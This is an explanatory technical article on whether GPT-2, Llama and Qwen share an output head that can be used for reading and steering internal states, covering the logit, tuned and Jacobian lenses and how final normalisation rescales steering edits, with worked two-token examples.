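# Whether decoder-only language models share architectural intervention points across model families

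## What are the final normalisation and unembedding, and what would sharing them mean?

A decoder-only language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token can be a whole word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's GPT-2, Meta's Llama models and Alibaba's Qwen models are examples. To generate text, the model picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs again.

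A decoder-only language model represents text as vectors (lists of numbers), one for each token position, and most of its computation updates these vectors step by step. At the end, the *final normalisation* rescales each vector, and the *unembedding matrix*, also called the language-model head, turns the result into one score for each token in the vocabulary. Together, these two operations form the *output head*.

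Nearly every decoder-only model ends with a final normalisation and an unembedding. This makes the output head an obvious candidate for a common intervention point, where researchers could use one method to read or change what any model is about to do. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) lists refusal, hallucination and sycophancy among the behaviours that people have altered by editing a model's internal vectors, and notes that choosing how strong to make these edits is still largely guesswork. A shared output head might remove some of that guesswork, depending on which of at least three different claims "shared" refers to.

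### One token's path through the network

GPT-2 is the easiest case to follow. *interpreting GPT*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, gives the dimensions of GPT-2's largest version, which has 1,558 million parameters. An embedding matrix stores a vector of 1,600 numbers for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. The model first looks up the incoming token's vector, then adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the text. The sum passes through 48 blocks, each of which returns another vector of 1,600 numbers.

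The blocks add to the vector and never replace it. Researchers call this running sum the *residual stream*. Each block has two sublayers: attention, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. In the notation of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, slightly condensed, a block turns the state *h* into a new state in two additions:

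$$h' = h + \mathrm{ATTN}(\mathrm{LN}(h)), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \mathrm{FFN}(\mathrm{LN}(h'))$$

LN stands for a normalisation layer. Only the copy of *h* that enters a sublayer passes through it. The residual stream itself stays unnormalised, and can grow, until the final normalisation. GPT-2, Llama and Qwen3 all use this arrangement, called *pre-norm*, but some other models place their normalisation elsewhere.

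After the last block the output head takes over. If *h* is now the final state at some position, the token scores, or *logits*, are

$$y = W\,\mathrm{LN}(h)$$

where *W* is the unembedding matrix, with one row for each token and one column for each coordinate of the state. The logit of a token is therefore the dot product of its row with the normalised state: a token scores high when the state points the same way as its row. The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities:

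$$p_t = \frac{e^{y_t}}{\sum_u e^{y_u}}$$

Only differences between logits matter here. Adding 5 to every logit leaves every probability where it was.

### Two ways to normalise

The LN in these formulas stands for one of two operations. The older is LayerNorm, which Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, proposed as a way to make training faster and more stable. It subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by a learned *gain* and adds a learned bias. For a vector *x* with *d* coordinates,

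$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x)_i = g_i\,\frac{x_i-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}} + b_i, \qquad \mu=\frac1d\sum_j x_j, \qquad \sigma^2=\frac1d\sum_j (x_j-\mu)^2$$

The small constant ε, usually a hundred-thousandth or a millionth, prevents division by zero and otherwise hardly matters.

Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, guessed that the division did the useful work and the subtraction did very little. Their RMSNorm drops the mean and divides by the root mean square of the coordinates. In the form that language models use, it has a gain and no bias:

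$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)_i = g_i\,\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_j x_j^2+\varepsilon}}$$

Their experiments on translation, image and question-answering models supported the guess. RMSNorm gave comparable results and cut running time by 7 to 64 per cent.

LayerNorm and RMSNorm give the same result, gain and bias aside, on a vector whose coordinates average to zero, as Zhang and Sennrich point out. So LayerNorm amounts to subtracting the mean, applying RMSNorm and adding the bias. In a final LayerNorm, the bias is multiplied by *W* and adds an amount to each token's logit that is the same in every context. A model with a final RMSNorm has no such constant term.

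### A worked example

In a small example, a model's states have two coordinates and its vocabulary has two tokens, A and B. The unembedding matrix's row for A is (1, 0) and its row for B is (0, 1), so A's logit is the first normalised coordinate and B's is the second. The final normalisation is RMSNorm with a gain of 1 on both coordinates and an ε small enough to ignore. The final state is (3, 4).

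The mean of the squares is (9 + 16)/2 = 12.5, whose square root is about 3.54. Dividing (3, 4) by this gives the two logits, 0.85 and 1.13. Their exponentials are 2.34 and 3.10. Softmax divides each by their total, 5.44, which gives A a probability of 0.43 and B 0.57.

Without the normalisation, the logits would have been 3 and 4, and B's probability would have been 0.73. A state of (30, 40) would have made B nearly certain. With RMSNorm, (30, 40) gives the same probabilities as (3, 4), because the division cancels any common factor. The probabilities therefore depend on the direction of the final state, not its length.

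LayerNorm gives a different result for the same state, (3, 4). The mean is 3.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the normalised state is (−1, 1) and B gets a probability of 0.88. Using two dimensions exaggerates the difference, because LayerNorm can then return only (−1, 1) or (1, −1) for unequal coordinates. Subtracting the mean removes one dimension, out of two here but out of 1,600 in GPT-2.

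### The output heads of GPT-2, Llama and Qwen

GPT-2 ends in a LayerNorm with gain and bias. Llama and Qwen end in RMSNorm, which, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out, has no shift parameter. None of the three adds a bias in the unembedding step itself. (Qwen2 did have biases, but in its attention layers, and Qwen3 dropped them.)

The families also differ in whether they use *tied embeddings*, which use the same matrix to look up input tokens and score output tokens. In *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) surveyed 291 public model repositories and found 101 tied models and 190 untied ones. They read the setting from each configuration file or, if the file didn't specify it, checked whether the weights included a separate output matrix. For Llama 3.1 and 3.2, they used copies uploaded by a third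 party, Unsloth.

| Release | Final normalisation | Bias | Embedding and unembedding | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, all four sizes | LayerNorm | yes | tied | 50,257 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RMSNorm | no | untied | about 128,000 |
| Llama 3.2 1B and 3B | RMSNorm | no | tied | about 128,000 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B | RMSNorm | no | tied | 151,669 |
| Qwen3 8B, 14B and 32B | RMSNorm | no | untied | 151,669 |
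| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | RMSNorm, zero-centred | no | untied | 248,320 (padded) |

The Qwen3 rows are based on the Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), and the Llama vocabulary comes from *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026). Llama 3.2 is the newest Llama release in the census, which does not include Llama 4.

In the recent releases, small models tie the embedding and unembedding, using one matrix for both, and large models do not, probably because a second matrix would enlarge a small model proportionally more. Qwen3 1.7B has states of 2,048 coordinates, so one matrix takes up about 311 million of its 1.72 billion parameters, and a second would make the model 18 per cent bigger. In Qwen3 8B, one matrix is under 8 per cent of the total. But GPT-2 ties at every size, and Liu and colleagues list Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, an older and quite small Qwen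 model, as untied. A tool meant to work across Qwen models therefore has to handle both cases.

Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, from August 2026, differs from the other models. The serving project vLLM's page *Qwen3.8 Flash Next* presents it as a preview of the Qwen4 architecture. Its vocabulary figure comes from *Qwen3.8 Flash Next GGUF*, a page that reproduces Qwen's model card; "padded" means the matrix has some spare rows that correspond to no token. A user's comparison of configuration files, *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next (Qwen 4 - Preview) vs 3.8 27B*, found the same vocabulary figure in the more conventional Qwen3.8 27B. "Zero-centred" means the file stores each gain as its difference from 1, so code that reads the stored number as the gain itself will compute the wrong result.

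The larger change comes before the output head. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a residual stream with four parallel branches. Each sublayer normalises all four, weights their coordinates with a gate that depends on the current state, and averages them into one input. It then writes its output back to every branch, at a different strength for each. In GPT-2, the last state is a single vector, the residual stream after the last block. In the Qwen model, four vectors must be combined into one before the model can compute token scores, and a researcher who wants to edit the residual stream just before the output head must first decide which branches to edit.

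### Reading and steering

One of the two uses of an intervention point is *reading*, which means computing something from an internal state without changing how the model runs. The essay *interpreting GPT* introduced a well-known way to do this, called the logit lens. It multiplies the state after a middle block by the unembedding matrix, as though the network had ended there, to produce a ranked list of tokens.

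*Steering* changes the state and lets the computation continue from the altered version. The common form is an addition,

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

where *v* is the steering vector and α the strength. To get *v*, researchers often run the model on two sets of texts, one that shows the behaviour they want and one that does not, and subtract the average state of the second set from the average state of the first.

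Being able to read a behaviour from a model's state does not guarantee that changing the state will change the behaviour. The state can carry a readable trace of the behaviour without producing it, just as a thermometer shows a room's temperature but heating the thermometer does not warm the room.

### Three senses of sharing

*Structural sharing* means that the same operation sits at the same place in each family's computation. The output head is an example, since GPT-2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 all normalise the final hidden state and multiply it by a matrix with one row per token. LayerNorm and RMSNorm are not identical, but *Pre-RMSNorm and Pre-CRMSNorm Transformers* (2023) repeats the point that they give the same result on zero-mean vectors, so it seems fair to treat GPT-2's output head as Llama's with a mean subtraction and a fixed offset added. A reader can check nearly all of this from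 configuration files and code, without running an experiment.

*Functional sharing* means that the same kind of intervention at that place has the same kind of effect in each family. Establishing this does take experiments, and those by Taimeskhanov and colleagues show what a positive result looks like. They steered eleven models, from a small GPT to models with several billion parameters, towards twelve concepts such as joy, evil and sycophancy. At every steering strength, they sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts and used another model, Gemma 3 12B, to judge whether the concept was present. As the strength rose, the share of completions with the concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve. The models' error in predicting ordinary web text rose on both sides of zero strength and levelled off at the extremes. The curves had roughly these shapes across the models, with exceptions at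 some layers and strengths, where a punctuation mark became the most likely next token and the output became incoherent.

Those main experiments steered a middle layer, so they illustrate functional sharing but don't establish it for the output head. The same method worked across models, but it used a separate vector for each, computed from that model's own states, so no vector had to transfer between models.

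*Directional transfer* is the further claim that a direction found in one model works in another, either unchanged or after applying a fitted map. Suppose someone computes a joy vector in Qwen3 4B and adds it to a branch of the residual stream in the newer Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The vector needs no conversion because both models' states have 2,560 coordinates. If the newer model's text became joyful as well, that would be directional transfer.

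The first claim comes closest to implying the second when the effect is a change in a single token's score. Adding α times the difference between token B's and token A's rows of the unembedding matrix to the normalised state raises B's logit relative to A's by α times the squared length of that difference. This is true of any model with this kind of output head, however it was trained. But no row corresponds to refusal or sycophancy. These behaviours spread over many tokens and positions, and the shared formula doesn't establish whether intervening at the output head produces them, or produces them equally well in two families whose matrices were trained separately.

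Transferring a direction from one model to another is harder still. Often the vectors differ in size, so they can't be copied directly. For example, a vector of 1,600 numbers from the largest GPT-2 cannot be added to a state of 2,048 numbers in Qwen3 1.7B. Matching rows of the unembedding matrices by number doesn't help either, because each family numbers its own vocabulary and the same row will usually belong to different strings. Even when the sizes match, the same direction may mean different things in the two models, and *interpreting GPT* raises a version of this problem for the layers of a single network. Each layer could rotate its vectors in some arbitrary way and the network could still compute exactly the same function, but the unembedding matrix would then produce nonsense when applied to the middle layers.

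We can build a second network by rotating everything in the two-token model a quarter turn anticlockwise. The state (3, 4) becomes (−4, 3), A's row becomes (0, 1) and B's row becomes (−1, 0). Rotation does not change a vector's length, so RMSNorm still divides by 3.54. The logits are still 0.85 for A and 1.13 for B, so the two models cannot be told apart from their outputs alone.

Adding (0, 1) to the final state before it is normalised has opposite effects in the two models, even though they behave identically without it. In the original model, the state becomes (3, 5) and B's probability rises from 0.57 to 0.62. In the twin, the state becomes (−4, 4) and the two logits are equal, so B's probability falls from 0.57 to 0.50.

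Someone who knew about the quarter turn could turn the steering vector too. Adding (−1, 0) to the twin's state brings B to 0.62, just as in the original. The phrase "after a fitted map" allows for cases like this. But GPT-2 and Qwen3 are not rotated copies of each other. They come from different training runs on different data, and nothing about their output heads guarantees that such a map exists between them.

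## What can the output head read from earlier layers?

The logit lens applies the output head to the state after an earlier block instead of the last one. This always produces a score for every token because states have the same number of coordinates at every depth. The scores from earlier layers are more meaningful in some models than in others, and in several models they mean very little.

### What the lens leaves out

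Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, derive the lens from the way blocks add to the residual stream. Let $h_\ell$ be the state after block $\ell$ in a network of $L$ blocks, and let $F_k$ be everything that block $k$ adds. The final state is $h_\ell$ plus the contributions of all the later blocks, so the logits are

$$y = W\,\mathrm{LN}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} F_k\Big)$$

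The logit lens sets the sum to zero:

$$y_\ell = W\,\mathrm{LN}(h_\ell)$$

In the two-token model from the worked example, suppose the state after a middle block is (4, 2) and the later blocks add (−1, 2), for a final state of (3, 4). The model's output gives B a probability of 0.57. The logit lens divides (4, 2) by its root mean square, 3.16, which gives logits of 1.26 for A and 0.63 for B, so B gets a probability of only 0.35. This is a wrong forecast of the output, but it may still be a fair description of the middle of the computation, if A was ahead until the later blocks reversed the order.

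After the last block there are no later contributions to delete, so the lens returns the model's own output exactly. This is true by construction for any model with this kind of output head, even one on which the lens fails at every other layer, so agreement at the last layer is no evidence that the lens works. *Silent Dissent* (2026), which applies lenses to Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, leaves the last layer out of its analysis for this reason. At earlier layers, the derivation shows what the lens omits, but experiments are needed to measure how much the omission matters.

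### GPT-2 in 2020

The first experiments were encouraging. In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist ran the largest GPT-2 on part of the abstract of the GPT-3 paper and printed the top-scoring token at every second layer. In the very early layers, the top token was often nonsense and sometimes a word of the right part of speech or register. By the middle layers, there was usually a reasonable candidate, which the later layers refined. The plots normalised each state but left out LayerNorm's learned gain and bias, whereas later papers apply the whole output head.

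The lens converged on GPT-2's own output, whether or not that output was correct. After "GPT-3, an aut", for example, it first gave "oreceptor" and later the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", it gave "million" and then a comma, which was GPT-2's final prediction, although the correct word was "billion".

In most cases, the token that GPT-2 finally ranked first was already near the top by the middle layers. In one exception, the test sentence repeated a phrase containing the word "plasma". GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word's rank under the lens stayed poor until the last few layers.

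The essay's most surprising observation was that after a single block, the lens's distribution was already closer to the final output than to the input, rather than shifting gradually across layers from the current token to the next one. Two readers suggested also measuring the distance from the input, and this made the change look less abrupt. Input tokens often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands, which is fairly high in a vocabulary of about 50,000, but they were almost never at the top.

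The architecture allows arbitrary rotations between layers, which would stop the lens from working, but the essay gives two reasons why training tends not to produce them. The first is the residual connection. A block only adds to the state, so it can easily learn to leave the state unchanged, and coordinates tend to keep their meaning from layer to layer unless something favours a change.

The other is weight decay, a penalty during training on the sum of the squared weights. Because the weights are squared, one large change is penalized more than many small ones that add up to it. If a single block makes a change of size 1, the penalty is 1, but if ten blocks each make a change of size 0.1, the total penalty is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. Training therefore favors moving the network's state towards the output bit by bit, so an intermediate state should look like a rough version of the final one.

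Both reasons apply to models other than GPT-2. Llama and Qwen models also have residual connections, and most models are trained with weight decay, as *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) points out. The lens should work on nearly every model if these reasons were sufficient, but they only describe tendencies, and nostalgebraist already noted that they don't explain why the input disappears so abruptly.

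### GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT

Within a year there was a counterexample. nostalgebraist tried the lens on GPT-Neo, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI, and found that it extracted nothing useful. A modified version, the *extended lens*, keeps the last block and deletes only the blocks between:

$$y_\ell = W\,\mathrm{LN}\big(h_\ell + F_L(h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $F_L(h_\ell)$ is what the last block adds when it receives the early state directly. This could help if the last block performs a conversion that the output head relies on, but it helped only partly. In an example from Belrose and colleagues, GPT-Neo-2.7B gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21.

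They also found failures in BLOOM, a multilingual model, and OPT-125M, the smallest of a series from Meta. In more than half the layers of both models, the lens's top token was often the input token, which GPT-2's early layers almost never produced. Tied embeddings are one possible cause, although GPT-2 also ties its embeddings. So a researcher who applies the lens to a middle layer may get an early prediction of the next token in one model and a copy of the current token in another, and the formula provides no way to tell which.

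Even plausible readings can be skewed. To measure this, Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's probability for each token over a large sample of text, did the same for the model's real output, and compared the two averages by their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\,\log_2\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

which is zero when *p* and *q* are identical. Here *p* is the average output and *q* the average reading. On GPT-Neo-2.7B the divergence was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. A gap of 4 bits means that the lens gave the tokens the model actually favours, on a (geometric) average, a sixteenth of the probability they should have had. By the same measure, the outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two models from one family that differ in size by a factor of 75, are only 0.0068 bits apart.

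The lens readings drift in a predictable direction from layer to layer. Someone who knew which tokens the lens underrates could predict, at every layer, that later readings would tend to rate those tokens higher. The sequence therefore does not behave like a rational belief that improves as evidence comes in, because such a belief would not drift predictably.

The lens fails on GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT even though all three have the standard output head, so having that head is not enough to make a model's earlier layers readable. These models are old, so they are not a good guide to how often the lens fails today.

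### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues traced the failures to two assumptions. The first is that the later contributions can be set to zero, which is reasonable only if they are small or cancel out on average. In the two-token example, if the later blocks added (−1, 2) to every state, the lens would be wrong in the same direction every time, and adding (−1, 2) before the output head would fully correct the error. The second assumption is that coordinates mean the same thing at every depth. In Pythia 12B, however, the correlations between coordinates drifted steadily with depth, and a couple of coordinates with very large variance appeared suddenly at an early layer.

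Their remedy, the *tuned lens*, corrects both with an affine map, that is, a matrix and an added vector, for each layer:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = W\,\mathrm{LN}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

Training keeps the model frozen and adjusts only $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to minimise the average KL divergence between the model's final output and the lens's output. The target is the model's own prediction rather than the correct next token, which keeps the lens from learning facts about language that the model lacks. Every map starts as the identity, so an untrained tuned lens is a logit lens. Training took 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, and a full set of maps took less than an hour on an eight-GPU machine.

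In tests on GPT-2, GPT-Neo, GPT-NeoX-20B, OPT, Pythia and BLOOM, the tuned lens consistently had much lower perplexity than the logit lens. Perplexity is an exponential measure of prediction error, and a perplexity of 20 corresponds to choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. On the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, the tuned lens's perplexity was lower at every layer and varied less from model to model. On BLOOM 560M, it was lower both with and without the last block kept in. The tuned lens also removed most of the logit lens's bias.

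A trained map could in principle exploit features that the model itself ignores, so they also ran a causal test. They searched for the directions on which the tuned lens depends most. To erase a direction, they replaced each state's component along it with the dataset average, then measured how much the lens's output changed. They then erased the same directions in the model's state at layer 18 of Pythia 410M and ran the remaining blocks. The two sets of effects had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small effect on the model.

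A second test, on Pythia 160M, replaced the part of the state along the ten most important directions with the corresponding part from another text. The lens's reading and the model's output changed in more similar ways at later layers, and the similarity was somewhat greater for the tuned lens than for the logit lens. This is good evidence that the tuned lens picks up information the model uses. But both tests used Pythia models, and how well a lens reads a layer need not predict how well steering works there.

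### What a learned map does to the claim of sharing

The tuned lens may be a better candidate than the logit lens for a common reading method because it works on GPT-Neo and BLOOM, where the logit lens fails. However, its success shows only that a learned transformation can recover the prediction from a middle layer, even if that layer doesn't use the coordinates the output head expects. Suppose a middle layer of the two-token model stored its states a quarter turn anticlockwise from those coordinates. The head would receive (−4, 3) instead of (3, 4) and give B a probability of 0.88 instead of the correct 0.57. A tuned lens would learn to reverse the rotation and give 0.57, whatever the angle.

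The tuned lens can therefore succeed at a layer whose coordinates have nothing in common with those of the output head, because it only needs some affine map that recovers the prediction. For the largest GPT-2, this map has about 2.56 million parameters per layer, which are learned by training on that model. If every layer of every model needs its own map, then the model families share a procedure for training maps at those depths, but not the maps themselves.

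Within a family, the differences are small. Belrose and colleagues found that a map trained on one layer usually worked on neighbouring layers with only a modest loss. Maps trained on Meta's original LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model that other developers had fine-tuned from it. At worst, the gap from the model's output grew by 0.3 bits per byte of text. On a set of chat conversations, the LLaMA maps showed no significant difference from maps trained on Vicuna itself. However, Vicuna started from LLaMA's weights, while GPT-2 and Qwen3 did not start from a shared set of weights.

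A tuned lens can also score well without using the hidden state. If $A_\ell$ were zero, the lens would return the same distribution for every input, and the best $b_\ell$ would make it resemble the overall frequencies of tokens in the model's output. This would predict poorly, but much better than noise. So a low perplexity at an early layer might mean that the state already carries a prediction, or that $b_\ell$ encodes which tokens are common.

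### Newer families without a learned map

The case for a shared reading point would be stronger if the plain logit lens worked on newer families without any training. Csordás and colleagues tested this mainly on Llama 3.1 70B, using ten problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. At each layer, they computed the KL divergence between the lens's reading and the final output, and the overlap between their top five tokens. Around the middle of the network, the divergence began to fall and the overlap began to rise sharply. Their supplementary results extend the analysis to smaller Llama models and Qwen3.

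They also had independent evidence of a change at the middle. Skipping a layer in the second half made the prediction at the current position worse but hardly changed the predictions at later positions, while skipping one in the first half affected both. They interpret this to mean that the second half mostly refines the distribution for the next token. That would explain why the output head starts to give sensible readings there, since the head also produces a next-token distribution. They used only ten problems, all in mathematics, so the exact depth is not very reliable.

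Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) covered many more models in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*. They took 50 heavily downloaded open models, including Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral types, cut each one off after every layer, and attached its output head to make a smaller language model. They scored 10,000 texts with each of these truncated models. Models of the same type followed similar paths from the first layer to the last.

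That similarity holds within model types, but the types don't all follow one path. Moving up one layer typically changed the lens's reading more than switching to another type of model changed the final output. The median divergence was 3.0 bits per byte between adjacent layers, with a standard deviation of 13, and 2.2 between finished models of different types. Kishino and colleagues warn that their readings from shallow layers are very noisy, which probably explains some of the divergence between layers.

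### Rare words or common words?

The logit lens and the tuned lens disagree about the next token in a model's early layers, although they should roughly agree if those layers held a draft of it. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) compared the two lenses on GPT2-XL (the largest GPT-2), Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. Each model was given Wikipedia passages cut off at random points, and the top token at every layer was sorted by how common it is.

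Under the tuned lens, early layers mostly produced common tokens. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75 per cent of the top tokens were among the ten most frequent in the corpus, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. Nearly 80 per cent of those early predictions changed by the final layer. Llama 3 8B showed a similar pattern. Gupta and colleagues conclude that models begin with statistical guesses and refine them as context accumulates.

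Under the logit lens, the early layers mostly produced rare tokens (those outside the thousand most frequent). Gupta and colleagues put this down to the lens failing to decode these layers. Most of the vocabulary is rare, so a roughly random choice will usually be a rare token. Their explanation also fits the "weird nonsense" that nostalgebraist had reported from GPT-2's early layers.

It is less clear that the tuned lens was right. Its training loss gives frequent tokens more weight, so Gupta and colleagues retrained it with the contribution of "the" to the loss cut by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most common top token in early layers. They take this as evidence that the early states contain guesses of frequent tokens. But the check only addresses the weight of one token in training, not whether the lens's output depends on the state at all. A lens that relied on its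 added vector would also favour common words at every early layer.

Their best evidence doesn't rely on either lens. They took the state at the answer position while a model was labelling the sentiment of a sentence, and inserted it at the same layer while the model was answering a multiple-choice question. When they did this at early layers, the model still answered with a letter from A to D, but at later layers it answered "positive" or "negative". This happened in all four models tested, so the models first determine the kind of answer and then the specific one. The layer where the switch happened agreed well with the tuned lens's estimate in GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 2 7B, but not in Llama 3 8B, because the lens kept "neutral" among the top tokens although it wasn't one of the options.

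### The Jacobian lens

A group at Anthropic has since proposed a third lens and compared it with the other two. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, begin from a causal question: if the state at layer $\ell$ changes slightly, how does the final state change? The answer, to a first approximation, is a matrix of rates of change called a Jacobian. It differs from one text to another, so they average it over a thousand short texts, and over the effects on the current position and all later ones:

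$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \quad t' \ge t, \qquad \mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The logit lens is the special case of the Jacobian lens in which $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix. Unlike the tuned lens, the Jacobian lens has no training target. It ranks words by how strongly a state disposes the model, on average, to produce them now or later, so the top-ranked words may not include the next token.

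The lenses were tested on prompts that require an unstated intermediate step. In one prompt, the step is Mars and the answer is "red". The tuned lens returned "red" from 38 per cent of the way through the network onwards, but never Mars. The logit lens returned fragments such as "vah" before 58 per cent, then Mars, then "red". The Jacobian lens returned "color", then Mars, then "red". Across six sets of such prompts, the Jacobian lens recovered the most intermediate steps and the tuned lens the fewest. The table shows the general pattern for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

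| Depth, per cent | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–33 | noise | no meaningful reading | noise |
| about 38–58 | mostly fragments | eventual output | intermediate concepts |
| about 62–92 | intermediate concepts | eventual output | intermediate concepts |
| last few layers | next token | next token | next token |

The order reverses when the lenses are judged on predicting the output, which is the tuned lens's own criterion. The tuned lens is then the best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens is worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. Before the last few layers, whether a layer is readable therefore depends on whether the reader wants the model's eventual answer or the steps towards it.

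Gurnee and colleagues also analyzed the components of the tuned lens. In the first third of the network, its matrix was effectively the identity, and nearly all of its advantage over the logit lens came from the added vector, which is the same for every input. If the same is true of Pythia and Llama, much of the "statistical guessing" that Gupta and colleagues describe could come from the lens. Nobody seems to have checked, though it would be easy to remove the added vector from the published lenses and repeat the analysis.

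The comparison covers only Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5, with some results repeated on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Still, the logit lens became useful in the upper part of Sonnet 4.5, much as it did in Llama 3.1. The effect of keeping the last block was less consistent. It helped somewhat on GPT-Neo, but on Sonnet 4.5 it sometimes made the readings noisier, so Gurnee and colleagues stopped their Jacobian one block before the end.

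Other researchers soon applied the method to open models. *U-Space* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, uses published Jacobian lenses for Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, and notes that each matrix is specific to one checkpoint (one saved set of weights). The tuned lens has the same limitation. In *Silent Dissent*, it led the researchers to refit a lens even within a model family. Ready-made lenses existed for the study's Qwen and Llama models, but the one for Gemma came from the base model, so the researchers fitted a new one to the instruction-tuned version and kept the old one as a secondary check. The new fit needed only 100 short texts.

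One matrix per layer may also not be enough. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026), which examines four open models, argues that an average of many Jacobians need not behave like any one of them. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a refinement by Ayonrinde and Lindsey that partly addresses this objection. It sorts the states at each layer into eight clusters, computes a separate average for each, and combines the eight with fitted weights. This may well improve the readings, but it requires computing even more numbers separately for each model. The logit lens needs only the model's own weights, but the evidence for using it across current families is limited to roughly the upper half of the network.

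## What does the final normalisation do to a change made before it?

A vector added to the residual stream passes through the final normalisation before it affects any token's score. The normalisation rescales the whole state, including the parts the vector did not change, so the effect of the edit depends on the state as well as on the vector. A change made after the normalisation is not rescaled this way.

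### Small changes

Suppose a state *h* has *d* coordinates and a root mean square of *r*. With ε small enough to ignore, RMSNorm returns $g \odot h/r$, where ⊙ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate. Adding a small vector δ to *h* has two effects. It adds δ/*r* to *h*/*r*, and it changes *r* itself by $h\cdot\delta/(dr)$, which stretches or shrinks the rest of the state. Combining the two, and using the fact that $dr^2 = \|h\|^2$, gives the first-order change:

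$$\Delta\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) \approx g \odot \frac{1}{r}\left(\delta - \frac{h\cdot\delta}{\|h\|^2}\,h\right)$$

The subtracted term is the component of δ that points along *h*. That component only makes the state longer or shorter, and the division cancels it. The normalisation then divides the rest of δ by *r* and multiplies it by the gain.

In the two-token model with a final RMSNorm, suppose we push the state (3, 4) slightly towards A by adding (0.3, 0). The push's component along the state is (0.108, 0.144), and removing it leaves (0.192, −0.144). Dividing by the state's root mean square, 3.54, gives (0.054, −0.041). B's logit falls even though the push didn't change B's coordinate. A's probability rises from 0.43 to 0.45, and an exact calculation gives the same result to two decimal places.

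Because the final normalisation divides by *r*, the effect of a given steering strength depends on the length of the state. A vector that overwhelms a short state will hardly move a long one. Lengths vary a great deal even within one model. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) reports that in GPT-2 Medium the state at the first token position grows to a measured length of about 3,600, close to ten times the length at other positions. A steering method meant for several model families would have to give the strength as a fraction of the state's length.

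The gain is less of an obstacle because researchers can fold it, along with the bias and the mean subtraction, into the neighbouring matrices, as Heimersheim (2024) points out in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*. At the output head, folding in the gain means multiplying each column of *W* by the corresponding gain. Only the division then remains as a separate step, and it is the same operation in GPT-2, Llama and Qwen.

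LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of δ's coordinates, so adding the same number to every coordinate has no effect. The division then cancels the component along the centred state. In the largest GPT-2, LayerNorm therefore cancels small changes in two of 1,600 directions, whereas RMSNorm would cancel them in only one. The two-token model has only two directions, so with LayerNorm no small change has any effect. For example, (3, 4) and (3.3, 4) both normalise to (−1, 1). But adding the larger change (3, 0) to (3, 4) gives (6, 4), which normalises to (1, −1) and raises A's probability from 0.12 to 0.88.

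### Large changes and saturation

The first-order formula becomes inaccurate for larger pushes. With RMSNorm, it predicts that adding (3, 0) will raise A's probability to 0.66, but the true figure is 0.60. The table shows the effect as the push grows, and its last column shows the result if *r* had stayed at 3.54.

| Added to (3, 4) | Normalised state | Probability of A | With *r* fixed at 3.54 |
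|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | (0.85, 1.13) | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| (0.3, 0) | (0.90, 1.09) | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| (3, 0) | (1.18, 0.78) | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| (30, 0) | (1.40, 0.17) | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| (300, 0) | (1.41, 0.02) | 0.80 | 1.00 |

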